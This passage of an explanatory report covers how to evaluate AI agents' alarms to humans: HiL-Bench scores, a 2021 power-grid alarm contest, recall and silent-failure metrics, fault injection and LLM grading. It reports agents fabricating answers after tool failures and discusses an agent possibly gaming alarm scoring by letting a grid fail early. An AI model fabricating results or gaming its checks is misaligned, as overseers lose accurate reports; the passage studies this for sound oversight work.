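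The page describes both Ask-F1 and Pass@3, but the ranking gives one number per model, which is almost certainly Pass@3. Most of the scores correspond to a whole number of the 300 tasks, such as 115 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 239 for Muse Wonder 1.0, and the printed margins of error fit a standard formula for proportions. GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 4.33 is also close to its pass rate of about 4% in the original results, and well below its Ask-F1 of 22% on database queries and 33% on software repairs.

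The 24% is also Pass@3, since it is the average of Claude Opus 4.6's original scores of 39.3% and 9.4%. The model has therefore gained 14 points on the same measure, which is too much to be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 15 points, from 20% to 35.33%, while the two GPT models' scores hardly changed. Something in the test has probably changed, such as the software, the limits on each run or the tasks, but Scale Labs doesn't explain the difference.

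Comparing 79.67 with 24 is therefore the wrong way to measure progress. Comparing 79.67 with 38.33 is safer, although the models may not all have run under identical conditions, and still shows that the best score has doubled. Progress has also spread to more developers. In October, Scale Labs listed only one model above 67, and by early December it listed five. The top two are too close to rank with confidence.

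Three cautions apply to these scores:

- Pass@3 allows three attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of 41% would be enough for a score of 79.67. An overnight job usually gets one attempt.
- The ranking doesn't include precision. A model that passes must have resolved every blocker, but it may have asked dozens of needless questions on the way.
- Nearly all the models ran in the same research harness, SWE-agent, with instructions that a knowledgeable person was available and that they should ask when stuck. GPT-5.5 has 39.67 in this ranking but passed only 7% of tasks in Codex with default settings. The two task sets may differ, but a company still shouldn't expect leaderboard results from an untested product.

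### A contest for timely alarms

HiL-Bench does not measure timing, since an answer is equally available at any point in the run. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 contest that scored agents on when they raised the alarm. About 100 participants built agents to run a simulated power grid. The agents faced 24 one-week scenarios in which power lines failed without warning. They could send an alarm to an imaginary operator, naming one of three regions where they expected trouble.

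Each agent had an attention budget of at most three units. An alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, so an agent that had used its whole budget had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm.

If the agent avoided a blackout, it got 100 points for alarms. If a blackout came without a valid alarm, it lost 200. An alarm was valid between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, because a later one left the operator no time to study the problem and an earlier one was too vague. The best time was 35 minutes ahead. For an alarm *m* minutes ahead, the published formula is

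*score* = 100 × (1 − |35 − *m*|/25) × *a*,

where *a* is 1 if the agent named the right region and 0.67 if it didn't. The published results fit this formula only if the fraction |35 − *m*|/25 is squared. An alarm 45 minutes ahead that named the wrong region got 56 points, for example, where the formula as printed gives 40. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

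The winning agent and the runner-up each avoided a blackout in 16 of 24 scenarios. The winner gave valid warning in five of its eight failures and the runner-up in four. The runner-up sent more alarms, 0.78 a day to the winner's 0.63, and spent 10% of the time unable to send one. In one scenario, it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and had no alarm budget left for a timely one.

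Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. The rule gave valid warning of 14 out of 24 blackouts when paired with an agent that did nothing to fix the grid, but only 10 when paired with an agent that tried to fix problems. The more capable agent resolved many overloads itself, so the rule wasted its alarm budget on them, and the remaining failures were harder to foresee. A company that upgrades its agents should therefore test its alarms again, even if the alarms haven't changed.

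This design has weaknesses as a measure of alarms. An agent that avoided a blackout got full marks no matter how many needless alarms it sent, and no real operator had to read the alarms. An agent could also have let the grid fail soon after an alarm to avoid the penalty for an unannounced blackout later. Marot and colleagues looked for this in the two best agents' failures and found no sign of it.

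### Measures for a system in use

A company with agents at work can't reduce all this to one score. It needs several measures, and each one can mislead in its own way:

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Cases that raised an alarm / all cases that needed a person | Nobody knows about every missed case |
| Precision | Warranted alarms / all alarms | People may dismiss real problems as false alarms |
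| Silent failure rate | Cases where no usable signal reached a person / all cases that needed one | It also leaves out cases that nobody has found |
| Alarms per person-hour | Alarms / hours of staff on duty | An average hides floods |
| Time to acknowledgment | Time from the alarm until a named person takes the case | Alarms that nobody takes drop out of the average |
| Share resolved | Warranted alarms that led to a working solution / all warranted alarms | Staff may close a case without fixing it |
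| Total cost | Staff time, delays and the damage from missed cases | The cost of damage is an estimate |

The company should calculate recall and precision separately for each type of alarm, because a high overall recall can hide poor recall for one type. For example, suppose 90 of the 100 cases a day are tool failures and 10 are contradictory instructions. The detector with 95% overall recall could catch all the tool failures but only 5 of the contradictory instructions.

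The silent failure rate can be higher than recall suggests. If 10 of the 95 warranted alarms go to an address that nobody reads, recall is still 95%, but 15 of the 100 cases fail silently. Wu also recommends reporting how long failures go unnoticed, because noticing one took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

With three people on duty around the clock, this detector's 590 daily alarms come to about eight per person per hour. EEMUA's recommended limit for process plants works out to six. The company should also record the number of alarms in the busiest ten minutes of each day, when people are most likely to miss something.

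The share of alarms that staff acknowledge before the deadline describes the service much better than the average time to acknowledgment, which leaves out alarms that nobody acknowledges. If staff acknowledge six out of ten alarms within five minutes and never acknowledge the other four, the average is under five minutes, but the share acknowledged before the deadline is 60% at best.

The company can compare false alarms and silent failures by their daily cost. At the earlier figures of $5 for a question and $50 for an error, the 580 alarms that people read cost $2,900 and the 15 silent failures cost $750. Halving the false alarms would save about $1,240, more than eliminating the silent failures would. If an error cost $500, the silent failures would cost $7,500 and the company should deal with them first.

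### Random checks and planted faults

To calculate recall, the company has to find out what the detector missed. It could take tasks that raised no alarm and check them by hand, but missed cases are rare, so a small sample will usually contain none. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems that nobody has tested yet, gives the standard formula for this situation. If *n* independent checks find no failure, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below

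1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

It takes 29 clean checks to show that the rate of missed cases is below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. In the example, 9,410 tasks a day raise no alarm. After 299 clean checks, up to 94 of those tasks could still be missed cases, so recall could be as low as 50%. After 2,995, recall would be at least about 91%, but at four minutes each, those checks would take 200 hours.

Fault injection is much quicker. Engineers cause a fault on purpose, so they know the task needs a person, and then check whether the alarm goes off. If they plant 60 independent faults and the detector catches them all, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of faults of that kind.

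Kaynar and colleagues, whose agents fabricated answers after tool failures, specified a tool and a piece of text for each task and introduced a fault at the first call that matched both. They created a fresh set of files for every run so that one run couldn't affect the next. They also ran every task without a fault. Such runs are essential for testing an alarm system because they show how often it raises a false alarm.

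An injected fault doesn't always take effect. In 118 of the 2,100 faulty runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. Kaynar and colleagues kept these runs in their totals. When testing an alarm, it would be better to report them separately, because otherwise the detector would seem to have missed a fault that never occurred.

In the invoice job, engineers could make a test copy of the bank feed return only 250 of the 400 payments. They should check that a named person receives the alarm and that the person's answer gets back to the agent. They should also vary the faults, because a detector that compares line counts will catch every short feed but might miss a duplicated payment.

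### Breaking the alarms on purpose

An alarm that never goes off may be broken, so Wu tests each new check by causing the problem it should catch, then undoing the damage. These tests exposed the 67 checks that ran empty code because the program running them had looked for their code under the wrong label. The tests also exposed checks that searched the project for certain text and found it in their own code.

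People need similar tests. Srivastava proposes giving credit for human review only after testing it with planted errors at a normal workload. For example, a manager could add ten alarms with wrong recommendations to a month of ordinary ones, using test payments that can't leave the account. If the accountants approve eight of the ten, a high approval rate for real alarms is little evidence that the agent's advice is good. The manager should also count how often the accountants reject sound recommendations, since someone who rejected everything would catch all ten errors.

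A few successful drills aren't strong evidence that staff will reliably intervene in time. In Srivastava's invented example, staff intervene in time in all ten drills, but the 95% interval for their true success rate runs from 69% to 100%.

### Failures that nobody has found

Planted faults only test for problems that someone has thought of. Of the 15 incidents Wu reviewed, 12 involved a kind of problem that no existing check covered. Wu later staged 16 failures, ten based on past incidents and six on suspected weak points. The system caught all 16, but only after the tests of suspected weak points had led to new checks. The final score is therefore good evidence that old failures won't return, but weak evidence about new ones.

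Counts from live work have a similar problem, because they leave out failures nobody has noticed yet. Suppose a company knows of 100 cases in a month that needed a person. The detector caught 95, and customers reported the other five, so recall appears to be 95%. If 40 more cases went wrong without anyone noticing, the true recall is 95/140, or 68%. The silent failure rate and the total cost will also look lower than they are.

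These gaps can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. If the careful company starts checking random tasks and finds 20 of the 40 hidden cases, its measured recall drops from 95% to 79%, although the detector hasn't changed. Managers who reward a low number of recorded failures will discourage people from looking for more.

A company can't remove this bias, but it can make it easier to see. Wu argues that every incident report should include how long the failure went undetected and who found it. If customers find most of the failures, there are probably others they haven't noticed or haven't reported. Srivastava recommends auditing some tasks at random, regardless of how risky they seem, and not assuming that an unmonitored part of the system is working because it raises no alarms.

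### Grading against known answers

When there are thousands of test runs, a language model usually classifies what happened in each one. Kaynar and colleagues compared two ways of doing this, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models first sorted 216 runs by the agent's behavior, such as retrying in a loop, drifting from the goal or fabricating, and chose the same category in 67% of runs. Agreement rose to 94% when they instead compared each final answer with the known right answer and marked it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure.

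Cohen's kappa corrects these figures for chance agreement:

*kappa* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*).

The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 21% for the behavior categories, which gives a kappa of (0.67 − 0.21)/0.79 = 0.58. For the outcomes, the implied chance agreement is about 33%, which gives a kappa of (0.94 − 0.33)/0.67 = 0.91. With a kappa of 0.58, using a different judge could easily change how common each kind of failure appears to be.

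Part of the improvement may come from having only three outcomes with clear boundaries. Agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, particularly when both come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes. Still, a known answer gives the judges something definite to check, whereas two careful readers can reasonably disagree about whether an agent drifted from its goal before it fabricated a figure.

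Trinh and colleagues used behavior categories to analyze why agents failed HiL-Bench. They report a kappa of 0.928, which measures how well one model agreed with itself when it repeated the classification. They also checked samples by hand, but a second judge might have sorted the failures differently. Such categories are useful for deciding what to fix, but unsuitable for tracking a company's failure rate.

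Grading by outcome can still reward lucky guesses. HiL-Bench avoids this by using blockers that are very hard to guess. A company can do the same with its planted faults. In the invoice test, the feed could contain random payment amounts that appear nowhere else, so an agent that never fetched the missing 150 payments would have almost no chance of reporting them correctly.
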